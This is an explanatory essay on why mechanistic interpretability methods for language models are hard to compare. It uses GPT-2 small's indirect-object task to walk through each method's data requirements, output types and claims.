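# Why interpretation methods for language models are hard to compare

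## What an interpretation method does, and what it means to compare two

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Its builders choose the architecture and the training procedure, but training sets the numbers inside the network, and nobody specifies what each number is for. An interpretation method is a procedure that takes a model and some data and returns a claim about what the model computes or why it gave a particular output. The result may be a score for each word of the prompt, a list of internal components, or a sentence in English. Much of this work is now called mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour.

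Researchers have produced many interpretation methods, but it is hard to tell whether two of them agree or which is better. Understanding why requires a rough picture of what a language model is.

### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Interpretability researchers still heavily use GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019. It cuts the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" into fourteen tokens, one for each word and one for the comma.

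Each token starts out as a vector, a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, which encodes the token and its position. This vector then passes through a stack of twelve layers. No layer replaces it. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result, so that (leaving aside a rescaling step known as layer normalisation):

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

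Researchers call the running vector the residual stream, and each token position has its own. The final vector is the sum of the starting vector and everything the components added. This is convenient for interpretation because a researcher can study one term of the sum at a time.

Two kinds of component add to the residual stream. Attention heads carry information between positions. For each token, a head computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, uses them to mix the information at those positions, and adds the result to the token's residual stream. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer, 144 in all, and "head 9.9" means head 9 of layer 9, counting from zero. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward sublayer) works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each, and maps the list back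 to the original size. The entries of the longer list are called neurons. The intermediate values in heads, neurons and the residual stream are all called activations, and they change with every prompt.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a raw score, called a logit, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits affect them. In TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook that accompanies a software library for this kind of research, "Mary" gets a logit of 18.09 and a probability of 70% on a close variant of the sentence above, while "John" gets 15.35 and 4.5%. The logit difference is 2.74, and e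 raised to 2.74 is about 15, the ratio of the two probabilities.

### One experiment on one sentence

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) made sentences of this type a standard test case, called indirect object identification. The wording with the apple comes from *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a benchmark for interpretation methods. The sentence should continue with "Mary", who receives the apple, and a simple rule gets the answer: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. According to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), the task is attractive because the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and there are earlier findings to check against.

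Even here, papers report different figures for how well GPT-2 small does the task. Wang and colleagues report that the model prefers the right name to the wrong one on 99.3% of 100,000 prompts, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. Mueller and colleagues let the model generate its most likely continuation and report 92%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* gives 79.7%. The papers use different prompts, and at least the 2022 and 2025 papers also use different scoring rules. If the test is what the model generates, a model that continues with "the" fails, no matter how far it ranks Mary above John.

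Suppose now that a researcher wants to know whether head 9.9 helps to produce "Mary". She writes a counterfactual input, a second prompt that differs in one chosen respect: "When Mary and John went to the store, *Mary* gave an apple to". The right answer is now "John", and the two prompts line up token by token. She runs the model on the original and finds a logit difference, Mary minus John, of +3.5. She runs it on the counterfactual, saves all the activations, and finds −3.5. Then she runs the original once more, but when the computation reaches head 9.9 she overwrites the head's output at the final token with the value saved from the counterfactual run, and lets the later layers proceed from there. The logit difference comes out at, say, +2.1. (The first two figures are close to the averages that TransformerLens measured over eight similar prompts, 3.55 and −3.55. The third is invented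 for illustration.)

This procedure is called activation patching. The patch moved the result by 1.4 out of the 7.0 that separate the two prompts, so head 9.9 gets a score of 0.2. This shows only that the head's output at that position differs between the two prompts, and that later computation uses the difference in a way that favours Mary over John. The score doesn't show how the head got its information or which other heads it works with, and it doesn't measure anything the two prompts have in common. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda notes that patching between a similar pair of prompts shows nothing about how the model recognises that a name should come next, because a name should come next in both. A head that raised every name's logit equally would score zero, even though the model might be unable to do the task without it.

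The researcher could also insert an activation from the original run into the counterfactual run and measure how far this restores the answer "Mary". The direction hardly matters for this pair of prompts because, as the essay *how to think about activation patching* points out, the model performs the same task on both with the names exchanged. It does matter when the second prompt contains three unrelated names and so has no correct answer. Overwriting an activation in the original run then tests whether the head is necessary, while restoring one in the counterfactual run tests whether the head alone is enough to recover at least part of the answer. The two tests can give different results. Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name to the output only when the researcher has disabled the heads that usually do this. A small drop after removing a head is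 therefore weak evidence that the head did not contribute.

Patching is a kind of ablation, which means replacing a component's activation and observing what changes. The replacement can be zero, an average over many prompts, or, as above, the value from one counterfactual prompt. Wang and colleagues tried zero and got noisy results, possibly because later components rely on the usual average being there, and they settled on averages over prompts with three unrelated names. But an average can be a value that the model never produces. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of activations that lie on a circle, whose mean is the centre. Confusingly, many authors call all of these interventions "activation patching", as Mueller and colleagues note.

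### A method as a function

It helps to write an interpretation method as a function:

result = method(model, data, settings)

In the experiment above, the model is GPT-2 small and the data are two prompts. The settings are the researcher's other choices: heads as the unit, the final token as the position, logit difference as the measure, and the direction of the patch. The result is one number, or 144 numbers if she repeats the patch for every head. Nanda likewise describes activation patching as a function that takes a clean input, a corrupted input and a choice of activation, and returns a single real number. In practice, the researcher holds the two inputs fixed and varies the activation.

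"Activation patching" refers to many functions, because each choice of counterfactual gives a different one. If the second prompt only swapped the order of the first two names, leaving "Mary" as the answer, the experiment would detect heads that track a name's position in the sentence, which the earlier pair of prompts partly misses. Mueller and colleagues observe that replacing a name with a random one would change the task itself, from producing the right name to choosing the right name over a random one. They conclude that the counterfactual input largely defines the task. Any claim that one method beats another is therefore a claim about particular settings of each, even if it doesn't mention them.

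### Three meanings of "compare"

Someone comparing two methods may want to know whether they agree, whether one is more accurate, or whether one is more useful. People confuse these questions, but each requires different evidence.

Two methods can agree even if both are wrong. To agree, they must address the same question about the same model on the same data, and their results must be expressible in a common form. A difference in the question is easy to miss, as a second method on the Mary and John task shows. Direct logit attribution computes how much each head's output at the final token directly raised Mary's score relative to John's (up to the rescaling step). This is possible because the residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is a matrix multiplication. Like patching, the method yields one number for each of the 144 heads, and the TransformerLens notebook applies both to the same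 eight prompts. Direct attribution picks out heads 9.6 and 9.9 as strongly helpful and 10.7 and 11.10 as strongly harmful. Patching also flags heads in the middle layers, including 8.6, 8.10 and 7.9, and some earlier ones, such as 5.5 and 3.0.

The two methods were applied to the same model, prompts and unit, but they measure different things, so their results don't really conflict. Direct attribution counts only what a head writes directly to the output, while patching also counts its effect through later heads. The middle heads affect the output almost entirely through the late heads, so patching counts their effect and direct attribution mostly leaves it out.

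When two methods also use different units, someone has to decide which units in one correspond to which in the other. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) analysed the same task with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The paper reports "strong consistency" with the attention heads already known, and it matches each family of features to a family of heads by the role both seem to play. The two analyses agree on the roles but only partly on the individual heads. For one family, the paper names heads 7.3, 7.6 and 8.10, whereas the TransformerLens notebook has 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Whether that counts as the same finding depends on how close a match the reader wants, and neither method can settle that.

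Measuring accuracy requires everything that measuring agreement requires, plus a reference to compare the results against. Such a reference sometimes exists, as it does for attribution patching, which Nanda proposed as a fast approximation to activation patching. Attribution patching replaces the many separate patched runs with two forward passes and one backward pass, and estimates the effect of each patch from gradients. Both methods take the same two prompts and return numbers on the same scale, and attribution patching is designed to approximate the results of activation patching, so we can check its estimates directly against those results. Nanda found the approximation decent for small pieces such as a head's output and bad for large ones such as the whole residual stream.

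That is an unusually fortunate case. Most people want to know which mechanism GPT-2 small really uses, and no answer key exists for that question. Such answer keys exist only for small models that researchers have deliberately trained to contain a known mechanism. Wang and colleagues checked their explanation, a set of 26 heads, against three substitute criteria: whether those heads suffice to do the task, whether the set leaves out heads that take part, and whether it includes any that do not. They reported that it failed the hardest of these tests. An explanation can do well on one criterion and badly on another, so someone has to choose a criterion before two explanations can be ranked by accuracy.

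Usefulness is the easiest basis for comparing methods whose results take different forms. If the purpose is to find out why a model fails on certain prompts, or to remove a fact from it, then a ranked list of neurons can be compared with an English sentence by how well each helps with the job. Each method must be tested on the same job, with the same model and the same cases. Barez and colleagues rightly ask whether such jobs could be done just as well without interpretation, so the comparison also needs a baseline that uses none. A ranking by usefulness holds for the job tested and may not carry over to another. It also can't replace a ranking by accuracy. Barez and colleagues note that even a mechanism which researchers have identified and causally confirmed does not automatically give them reliable control over the behaviour.

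### Where the sources locate the problem

Three recent works give different reasons why interpretation methods are hard to compare. *Know-MRI* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a paper on software that runs several methods behind one interface, points to differences in input formats and outputs. For instance, the method Knowledge Neurons needs prompts that come with the correct answer, but Patchscopes does not. Mueller and colleagues complain that researchers usually test new methods against older ones in ad hoc ways, with metrics that may not generalise. Barez and colleagues trace the difficulty further back, to methods being optimised for different objectives. Researchers judge sparse autoencoders by how well they reconstruct activations, how few features they use and how good those features are, but judge methods for finding circuits (subsets of components that carry out a task) by coverage,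 faithfulness to the model or computational cost.

These complaints concern the data, the scale and the question respectively, and fixing one problem may not fix the others. For example, even if software accepted every input format, two methods could still be used to answer different questions.

Interpretation methods are hard to compare partly for historical reasons. Barez and colleagues trace the early studies to separate research communities, including natural language processing and computer vision, which sometimes used similar techniques but treated their work as separate. The communities are less separate now, but the habit persists to some extent. Rai and colleagues report complaints from within the field that studies under the newer "mechanistic" label often rediscover existing techniques and overlook the baselines set by older work.

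## What data each method needs before it can run

To patch head 9.9, the researcher needed two prompts that lined up token by token, so that she could patch activations from one into the other. She also needed two names whose logits she could subtract to measure the effect. Other methods have fewer, more, or different requirements, usually because of the arithmetic they use.

### Data and access

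A method's input format is the data that someone must supply before it can run, such as prompts, target words, labels and reference values. Choices about where in the model to look, such as the layer, are settings, not data. Input format is also separate from access, which is what the researcher can read or change in the model and what she can obtain from its training.

A researcher with the lowest level of access sees only the model's output text. That is enough for self-explanation, in which she asks the model which words of the prompt mattered. Liu and colleagues' software includes this method. With logits, she can measure how editing the prompt changes a word's probability. Some methods need activations, which they read or overwrite, and some need gradients, the rates at which an output changes as an activation or an embedding changes. Anyone who has the weights can compute all of these,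 but not necessarily get the training data, which a developer can keep private even after publishing the weights.

Some methods need little data but more access to the model than a chat window gives. An attention map, for example, needs only one sentence of text, but it can't be made from a chat window. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system of AI agents that runs interpretability experiments, includes a study that needed several levels of access. The study examined how models fail to separate facts from other people's beliefs. If a prompt states that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, a model may answer "Los Angeles" even when asked where the final really is. Output text is enough to detect this failure, which the paper reports in GPT, Gemini, Claude, Qwen, Pythia and OLMo models. Finding the attention heads involved required gradients,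 because the study ranked heads with the Fisher information matrix, which uses gradients to measure how sensitive the model's output is to each weight. Confirming what the heads do required overwriting activations. In the small model Pythia-1B, zeroing the head ranked highest for questions about the stated belief cut accuracy on those questions from 0.86 to 0.34. Tracing when such heads formed required copies of the model saved during training, so the study used Pythia and OLMo, whose developers release these copies, and its explanation therefore rests on fewer models than its evidence of the failure.

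### How the computation dictates the data

The logit lens needs very little. It applies the model's last step early, to an activation h from some intermediate layer. Rai and colleagues write it as

LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm(h) × W_U

where W_U is the unembedding matrix. One prompt supplies h, and the model supplies the rest. Nobody has to know the right answer, because the formula gives a logit for every token in the vocabulary. Attention maps also need only one prompt, since the model computes the attention weights anyway whenever it reads a text.

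Patchscopes has the model describe an activation in generated text, instead of decoding it with the unembedding matrix. The researcher takes an activation from one prompt and inserts it into a second prompt, designed so that the natural continuation describes whatever is at the insertion point. The second prompt might list a few names, each with a short description, and end in a placeholder that the activation overwrites. The method needs this prompt because the model can only describe the activation by continuing text that contains it.

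Integrated gradients, a method for scoring the words of a prompt, needs a target and a baseline. It needs a target because it computes the gradient of a single number, and a language model outputs tens of thousands of logits. The researcher must choose one logit or some combination of them. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) also requires a scalar output, such as the logit or probability of a target token, in its definition of causal attribution, a category that includes ablation.

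The baseline is necessary because a gradient at one point can mislead. Take F(x) = min(x, 1) at x = 2. The gradient there is zero, although x clearly raised the output above its value at x = 0. Integrated gradients moves the input in a straight line from a baseline x′ to its actual value x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance:

score = (x − x′) × average gradient between x′ and x

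With a baseline of 0, the average gradient is ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals F(2) − F(0). With a baseline of 1, the score is 0. The contribution of x is therefore undefined until someone specifies a baseline to compare it with. For text, the baseline often replaces each token's embedding with a vector of zeros. Software can fill in these zeros automatically, but using them is still an assumption about how to represent an absent word.

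Knowledge Neurons applies the same calculation to neurons. It scales one neuron's activation from zero up to its actual value and adds up the gradients of the correct answer's probability. This calculation needs only one prompt and its answer, but the method repeats it on several paraphrases and keeps the neurons that recur, because a neuron might score highly on one prompt by responding to the phrase "located in", whatever the landmark. Liu and colleagues therefore list both the correct answer and a set of prompts with the same meaning as required inputs.

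Causal tracing is used to look for the places where a model retrieves a fact. The researcher runs the prompt normally, then runs it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject, and then restores one activation at a time from the normal run to measure how far the probability of the correct answer recovers. The noise replaces a counterfactual input, so she doesn't need to write a second prompt. She must still mark which tokens form the subject, because noise on the whole prompt would also destroy the information about which fact to retrieve.

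Circuit discovery extends patching from single heads to the connections between components. For each connection, it tests what happens if the receiving component gets the value from the counterfactual run. It therefore needs everything patching needs, usually over many pairs of prompts, so that the circuit doesn't depend on one sentence. An average over a reference set of prompts can replace the individual counterfactuals, as in the 2022 study of the Mary and John task, but then someone has to choose the reference set.

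Distributed alignment search requires the most preparation. The researcher writes a causal model, a small diagram of named variables that she thinks the language model might compute, and tests whether one of them occupies its own set of directions in the activations. The method learns a rotation of the activation vector that lines the variable up with the first k coordinates. It runs two prompts, replaces those coordinates in the first run with the values from the second, rotates back and lets the model continue. It adjusts the rotation until the model's output matches what the causal model predicts after the same swap, so training can't start without the causal model.

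A probe learns from labelled examples, and the number it needs depends on how many dimensions the activation has. A linear probe on the residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 weights and a constant, so it can perfectly separate almost any set of 769 activations, even if the labels are random. Success on 500 training sentences is therefore not evidence that the activations encode the labelled property. The researcher needs either more than 769 training examples or a penalty on large weights, and in both cases a separate set of sentences for testing.

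Sparse autoencoders don't need labels, but they need far more text than methods that do, because they can't learn a feature that never occurs in the training text. If a feature is active on one token in 100,000, collecting a thousand examples of it takes about 100 million tokens. Once trained, the autoencoder can analyse a single prompt. Researchers who download a trained autoencoder don't need to collect the training text, but they are limited to features learned from a corpus someone else chose.

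Training-data attribution tries to identify which training texts led the model to an output, so it needs those texts. Barez and colleagues cover several versions, whose other requirements differ. OLMoTrace searches the training data for passages that match the output word for word, which requires a searchable copy of the data but no gradients. TracIn needs checkpoints saved during training. At each checkpoint, it multiplies the gradient for a training text by the gradient for the output, entry by entry, and sums the products. A large positive total means a training step on the text would also have made the output more likely.

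### One fact in ten formats

The table gives the record that each family of methods would need to study the fact "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of Paris". The prompt is this sentence without its last word. The wordings in the table are illustrative.

| Method | Record | What someone must invent | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, attention maps | The prompt | Nothing | Activations; for the lens, also the unembedding matrix |
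| Integrated gradients | The prompt; target "Paris"; a zero vector for each token | The baseline | Gradients |
| Knowledge Neurons | The prompt; "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of"; "The city that is home to the Eiffel Tower is"; answer "Paris" | The paraphrases | Activations and gradients |
| Causal tracing | The prompt; subject "The Eiffel Tower"; answer "Paris" | The marking of the subject and the strength of the noise | Activations, with overwriting |
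| Circuit discovery | The prompt with "Paris"; "The Colosseum is located in the city of" with "Rome"; more such pairs | The counterfactuals | Activations, with overwriting; gradients for fast versions |
| Probe | Thousands of sentences about landmarks, each labelled "in France" or "not in France" | The property, the sentences and the labels | Activations |
| Sparse autoencoder | Many millions of tokens of ordinary text, then the prompt | Nothing, once there is a corpus | Activations |
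| Patchscopes | The prompt; the activation at "Tower"; a list of names with descriptions that ends in a placeholder | The second prompt | Activations, with overwriting |
| Distributed alignment search | A causal model with the variables *city* and *country*; pairs of prompts; the expected answer after each swap | The causal model, the pairs and the expected answers | Activations, with overwriting; gradients |
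| Training-data attribution | The prompt with "Paris"; the training set | Nothing, if the training set is public | Training data; for many versions, also gradients |

Distributed alignment search needs data whose expected answers are derived from the causal model. Suppose the researcher swaps *city* from the Colosseum prompt into the Eiffel Tower prompt and leaves *country* alone. The model should now answer "Rome" when asked for the city, but still answer "France" when asked for the country. No real landmark has this combination of city and country, so no existing collection of facts contains the expected answers.

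Existing datasets provide some of the data listed in the table. According to Liu and colleagues, each record in Known-1000, a dataset of facts, contains a prompt, several rewordings, the correct answer, and the fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. This is enough for Knowledge Neurons and causal tracing, apart from the noise that causal tracing adds. The record contains no counterfactual, although a program could find one by looking for another subject with the same relation. It can't supply a causal model or a corpus. Software can match datasets to methods by comparing such fields, unless a method needs a hypothesis that the dataset lacks.

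Methods that need different data are hard to compare fairly. If circuit discovery uses carefully built pairs of prompts and the logit lens uses one sentence, circuit discovery also has the information about the task that the researcher put into the pairs. A better result from circuit discovery might then come from the method or from that extra information.

### What the formats leave out

The requirements also affect which questions researchers ask. Many methods score a single target token, which works for "Paris" but not for "New York". After the prompt "The Statue of Liberty is located in the city of", the next token should be "New", but that could also begin "New Orleans" or "New Delhi", so a method that explains the logit of "New" hasn't fully explained the answer. Mueller and colleagues avoid this problem in their benchmark MIB by using only single-token names. This makes the scores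 easier to interpret, but tokenisers tend to give whole tokens to frequent strings, so such a rule favours common names over rare ones.

Neurons can also be scored on longer answers. To find neurons that contribute to solving the school maths problems in the dataset GSM8K, Liu and colleagues gave the model each question plus the correct solution up to each token, scored each neuron's effect on the next token, and averaged the scores over the solution. But some tokens are easy to predict. In an answer about the location of the Statue of Liberty, for example, a model can predict "York" after "New" with little knowledge of the statue. Written solutions contain a lot of routine wording, so the average mixes neurons that help work out the answer with neurons that help finish phrases. The calculation also uses many problems. When Liu and colleagues compared the neurons found on different subsets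 of GSM8K, the overlap increased with the amount of data, reaching an average of 98%.

Patching is easiest when both prompts have the same number of tokens, because each activation from one run needs a matching position in the other. "The Eiffel Tower" and "The Colosseum" may well differ in length, which would misalign the positions after them. The researcher can look for a landmark with the right number of tokens, but this limits which facts she can use. Or she can patch only at the final token, which both prompts have, but this leaves out the landmark's own tokens, where important computation may take place. For example, when Liu and colleagues ran causal tracing on the prompt "MacApp, a product created by", they found that the MLPs had the largest effect at the last token of "MacApp".

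MIB also includes only pairs of model and task where the model reaches at least 75% accuracy. This threshold makes sense for patching. In the patching experiment, the score for head 9.9 was the change in logit difference divided by the gap of 7.0 between the two prompts. If a model can't do the task, that gap may be close to zero, and dividing by it turns random variation into large scores. It is also unclear what a circuit "for" a task would be in a model that doesn't perform it. But the threshold excludes tasks that a model mostly gets wrong, and a developer may be using interpretation to understand exactly those tasks. Some interpretation methods don't need the threshold. For example, a probe can be trained to detect the right answer in the activations of a model that outputs the wrong one, as long as someone has labelled the examples.

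### Long reasoning traces

All of these formats fit a short prompt followed by one word, but many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Suppose a model writes 5,000 tokens on a maths problem and gets it wrong. The logit lens still runs, but it returns a list of candidate words for every layer at each of the 5,000 positions. Integrated gradients needs a target token, and it isn't obvious which one to use. Patching needs a counterfactual trace that lines up with the original, but a model given a slightly different problem will write different text of a different length.

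*Thought Anchors* (2025) is hard to compare with most earlier work because it studies a whole reasoning trace. According to the paper, traditional mechanistic methods often focus on a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token. A trace consists of thousands of forward passes, and each token becomes input to the later ones. The paper therefore treats whole sentences as units. In one of its methods, the researcher cuts the trace at the start of a sentence, lets the model write the rest again many times, and repeats this for every sentence. If the answers change markedly once a certain sentence is in place, that sentence mattered. This resampling requires no gradients or activations, only the ability to make the model continue from a partial trace. However, it needs a lot of computation, since a trace of 100 sentences with 100 continuations each takes 10,000 runs.

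*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) presents AttriCoT, which needs a reasoning trace that the user has divided into units and doesn't rewrite it. The method fits linear equations for how the log probability of each unit depends on the units before it. By default, it leaves out one unit at a time and measures the effect. Each later unit serves as a target, so the user doesn't have to supply a correct answer or a second problem. The paper reports that, in tests on five datasets and four reasoning models, AttriCoT's scores matched the models' behaviour better than those of alternative methods. It also acknowledges that linear equations and leaving out single units are crude.

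Leaving a unit out can understate its effect. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) points out that removing one segment usually changes the final answer very little if the text after it stays intact. If a model works out that x = 7 in one sentence and uses the 7 in the next, deleting the first sentence does no harm, because the 7 is still there. This affects AttriCoT less than a method that scores only the final answer, since AttriCoT can still credit the first sentence with making the second more likely. Resampling avoids the problem because the model has to write the later text again. Keeping the later text fixed hides effects that pass through it, so leaving units out differs from resampling much as direct logit attribution differs from patching in the Mary and John task.

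The segment-level paper uses integrated gradients, with the final answer as the target. It divides the trace into segments at phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which reasoning models often write when they change course. This is easy and needs no human labels, but a model that changes its approach without writing such a phrase would produce one long segment. The tokeniser determines the smallest units in a short prompt, but researchers have to supply the division of a trace as part of the data. Two researchers who divide the same trace differently will get scores for different pieces of text.

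*From Outcome to Representation* (Li, Zhang and Shi, 2026) connects a whole trace to the model's internal components by changing the target from a token to an outcome, such as whether the final answer is correct. Its method, Integrated Policy Gradient, scores neurons or sparse features by their effect on that outcome. Correctness has no gradient, because a grader only marks an answer right or wrong. The method therefore uses the standard solution from reinforcement learning, which is to take the gradient of the log probability of everything the model wrote and weight it by the outcome. It combines this with a path from a baseline, as in integrated gradients. The user must supply a grader instead of a target token. This suits mathematics, where answers are easy to check, but someone who wants to study the quality of legal advice would first have to build a grader that she trusts.

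Transcripts of AI agents, which act through tools as well as writing text, include material from outside the model, such as file contents, error messages, and web pages. A score for how well earlier steps predict an error message would describe the model's expectations, not the cause of the error. Resampling also requires a copy of the agent's environment as it stood at the step where the researcher cuts the transcript. If she cuts it after the agent has deleted a file and lets the model continue differently, the model's next command needs a real response.

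## What kind of result each method returns

A method's output type is the kind of object it returns. Integrated gradients returns a score for each token of the prompt. Attention maps give a grid over pairs of tokens, and the logit lens gives one over tokens and layers. Researchers usually draw both as heat maps. Knowledge Neurons returns a ranked list of neurons. Circuit discovery returns a subgraph, a selection of components and the connections between them. A probe returns a direction in activation space and an accuracy. A sparse autoencoder returns a dictionary of features, each with a direction. A person or another model usually describes the features after looking at the texts that activate them. Patchscopes returns text, and training-data attribution returns a list of documents.

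### The sizes for one sentence

These results differ greatly in size, even for one small model and one short prompt. According to Hugging Face, a company that distributes models, GPT-2's default vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. Modular's *Step 01*, a programming tutorial, gives the width of each MLP as 3,072. The table combines these figures with GPT-2 small's 12 layers, 144 heads and 768-number vectors for the 14-token Mary and John sentence.

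| Result | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Token scores | One for each token | 14 |
| Attention weights | 144 heads × 14 × 14 | 28,224 |
| Logit lens | 12 layers × 14 positions × 50,257 tokens | 8,443,176 |
| Candidate neurons | 12 layers × 3,072 | 36,864 |
| Candidate edges | Explained below | 32,491 |
| Probe | 768 weights and a constant | 769, plus an accuracy |
| Feature dictionary for one layer | 24,576 features (for example) × 768 | 18,874,368 |
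| Sentence | None | Perhaps 20 words |
| Training documents | One score for each document | Unknown, because OpenAI never released the training set |

A researcher who uses the logit lens normally looks only at the top token in each cell, which reduces eight million probabilities to 168 tokens. Nearly half of the attention weights are zero because a head can't attend to later tokens, and she may plot only a few of the 144 heads. Before anyone compares two results, someone has usually chosen what to leave out of each, and the methods don't determine that choice.

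The number of edges depends on how the researcher draws the graph. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, using one node per head for the whole prompt. Of these edges, 28,512 connect one head to another. Each pair of heads in different layers has three edges, because the later head uses the earlier one's output separately for its queries, keys and values (queries and keys determine where the head attends, and values determine what it copies). The other 3,979 edges involve the MLPs, the input embedding or the output. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives each component a separate node at every token position, and reports an average of about 593,000 edges for sentences with the names in the same order as ours. A circuit with "1% of the edges" therefore has about 325 edges in the first graph and 5,900 in the second.

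Even on the same graph, methods can return a circuit in two different forms. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used the MIB benchmark. Entrants could submit a yes or no for each component or edge, in nine versions that kept from 0.1% to 50% of the model, or a single score for each, which the organisers cut off at the same nine sizes. On the graph with 32,491 edges, the smallest circuit would have 32 edges and the largest about 16,000. Scores can always be turned into a yes-or-no circuit, but they can't be recovered from one, because it doesn't record the order of the edges within it.

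### Same shape, different claim

Suppose a researcher applies integrated gradients to the Mary and John sentence, and also patches the residual stream at each position after layer 9. Each method returns fourteen numbers, which the researcher can label with the same fourteen words, but the two sets have different units. A high score at "to" means that the word itself mattered if the score comes from integrated gradients, whereas in patching it means that the vector at that position mattered, and by layer 9 the attention heads have copied information about the names into that vector.

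Results can also differ in scope. A patching score applies to one pair of prompts, while a probe direction summarises thousands of sentences and is meant to describe the model in general. Averaging patching scores over many prompts gives a more general result, but it can hide effects that differ between prompts. An edge that scores +0.3 on half the prompts and −0.3 on the other half averages zero, even though it affects every prompt. Arad and colleagues describe an entry whose developers noticed that some edges' scores changed sign between examples of the same task. The developers resampled the data and kept only edges whose sign stayed the same. This made the circuits more stable, but it also removed components that might be doing something different on each kind of prompt.

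The example depends on the scores having signs, and not all scores do. Attention weights run from 0 to 1 and add up to 1 for each token, so a head with a weight of 0.6 on "Mary" could either raise or lower Mary's logit. Scores from integrated gradients can be negative, but ranking them by absolute value discards the sign, so a head or token that lowers the answer's logit can rank as high as one that raises it.

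The least visible difference is whether a result shows causation. For example, all versions of training-data attribution can return the same kind of list, documents with scores. *Interpretation Meets Safety*, a survey by Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025), distinguishes versions that compare the internal vectors of a training text with those of the output. These find related texts but don't establish that the texts caused anything. Gradient methods such as TracIn get closer to measuring influence, but the survey notes that they poorly estimate the effect of removing a document from the training set. Any of these lists could easily mislead a developer who wants to know which documents to delete.

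A probe's accuracy is correlational too, and hard to interpret by itself. Barez and colleagues recommend training a second probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy. If the real probe reaches 95% and the random one 90%, most of the success reflects the probe's capacity to fit anything. The direction w that the probe returns can nevertheless serve in a causal test known as amnesic probing. The researcher removes from each activation h the part that lies along w,

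h without w = h − (h·w / w·w) w

and checks whether the model gets worse at some task. If it does, the model probably used what she removed. If it doesn't, there may be other copies of the information. The 769 numbers are the same in both experiments, so the difference between "the activations encode this" and "the model uses this" lies entirely in what she did with them afterwards.

### Two meanings of "neuron"

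A ranked list of neurons looks like an easy output type to compare, but researchers use the word for different things. In the work on Knowledge Neurons, a neuron is an entry of the long list inside an MLP. Rai and colleagues give a formula for the MLP, which for an input x amounts to

f = W_v σ(W_k x + b_k) + b_v

where σ is the nonlinear function and the W's and b's are learned weights. A knowledge neuron is one entry of σ(…), and GPT-2 small has 36,864 of them. In MIB, as Arad and colleagues state in a footnote, a neuron is a single dimension of any hidden vector, whether or not it follows a nonlinearity. For an MLP in the circuit graph, that usually means an entry of f. Heads and the input embedding have such neurons as well, which makes 157 × 768 = 120,576 in total. None of these is a knowledge neuron.

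The two lists can't be translated into each other item by item. A knowledge neuron adds a whole vector of 768 numbers to the residual stream, so it contributes to all the MIB neurons of its MLP, and each MIB neuron receives contributions from 3,072 knowledge neurons. The architecture also singles out knowledge neurons more than MIB neurons. Because σ acts on each entry separately, the entries of σ(…) are distinct parts of the computation. The choice of coordinates for the residual stream is more arbitrary. Leaving aside layer normalisation, one could rotate the stream, adjust all the weights to match and get a model with exactly the same outputs, in which coordinate 300 would mean something else.

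MIB does have a rule for converting between its own neurons and edges. Including a component counts as including all its outgoing edges, and including one of its 768 neurons counts as 1/768 of that. Head 9.9 has 76 outgoing edges on the graph described above (72 to the heads of the last two layers, three to MLPs and one to the output), so one of its neurons counts as about a tenth of an edge. This lets researchers plot circuits of neurons and circuits of edges on the same axis, but the rule is a counting convention and doesn't imply that ten neurons explain as much as one edge.

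### Three lenses

The logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens even share their unit. Each takes one activation h from an intermediate layer and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Let U stand for the model's own last step, from the rescaling to the softmax. Then

logit lens = U(h)

tuned lens = U(Ah + b)

Jacobian lens = U(Jh)

where A and J are matrices, b is a vector, and each layer has its own. For GPT-2 small, A and J have 589,824 entries per layer.

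The logit lens requires no fitting. It shows what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. This assumes that intermediate layers already use the same coordinates as the output, which can be badly wrong. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens systematically favours some tokens over others until the very end of the network, and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that it fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

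Training fits A and b so that the tuned lens's output is as close as possible to the model's final prediction over a large sample of text. The lens therefore estimates that prediction from h.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which here measure how much each entry of the final vector changes when an entry of h changes slightly. The researchers average these tables over a thousand passages of text, and over effects on the same position and all later ones. The lens's top tokens are therefore the words that h tends to make the model more likely to write, now or later.

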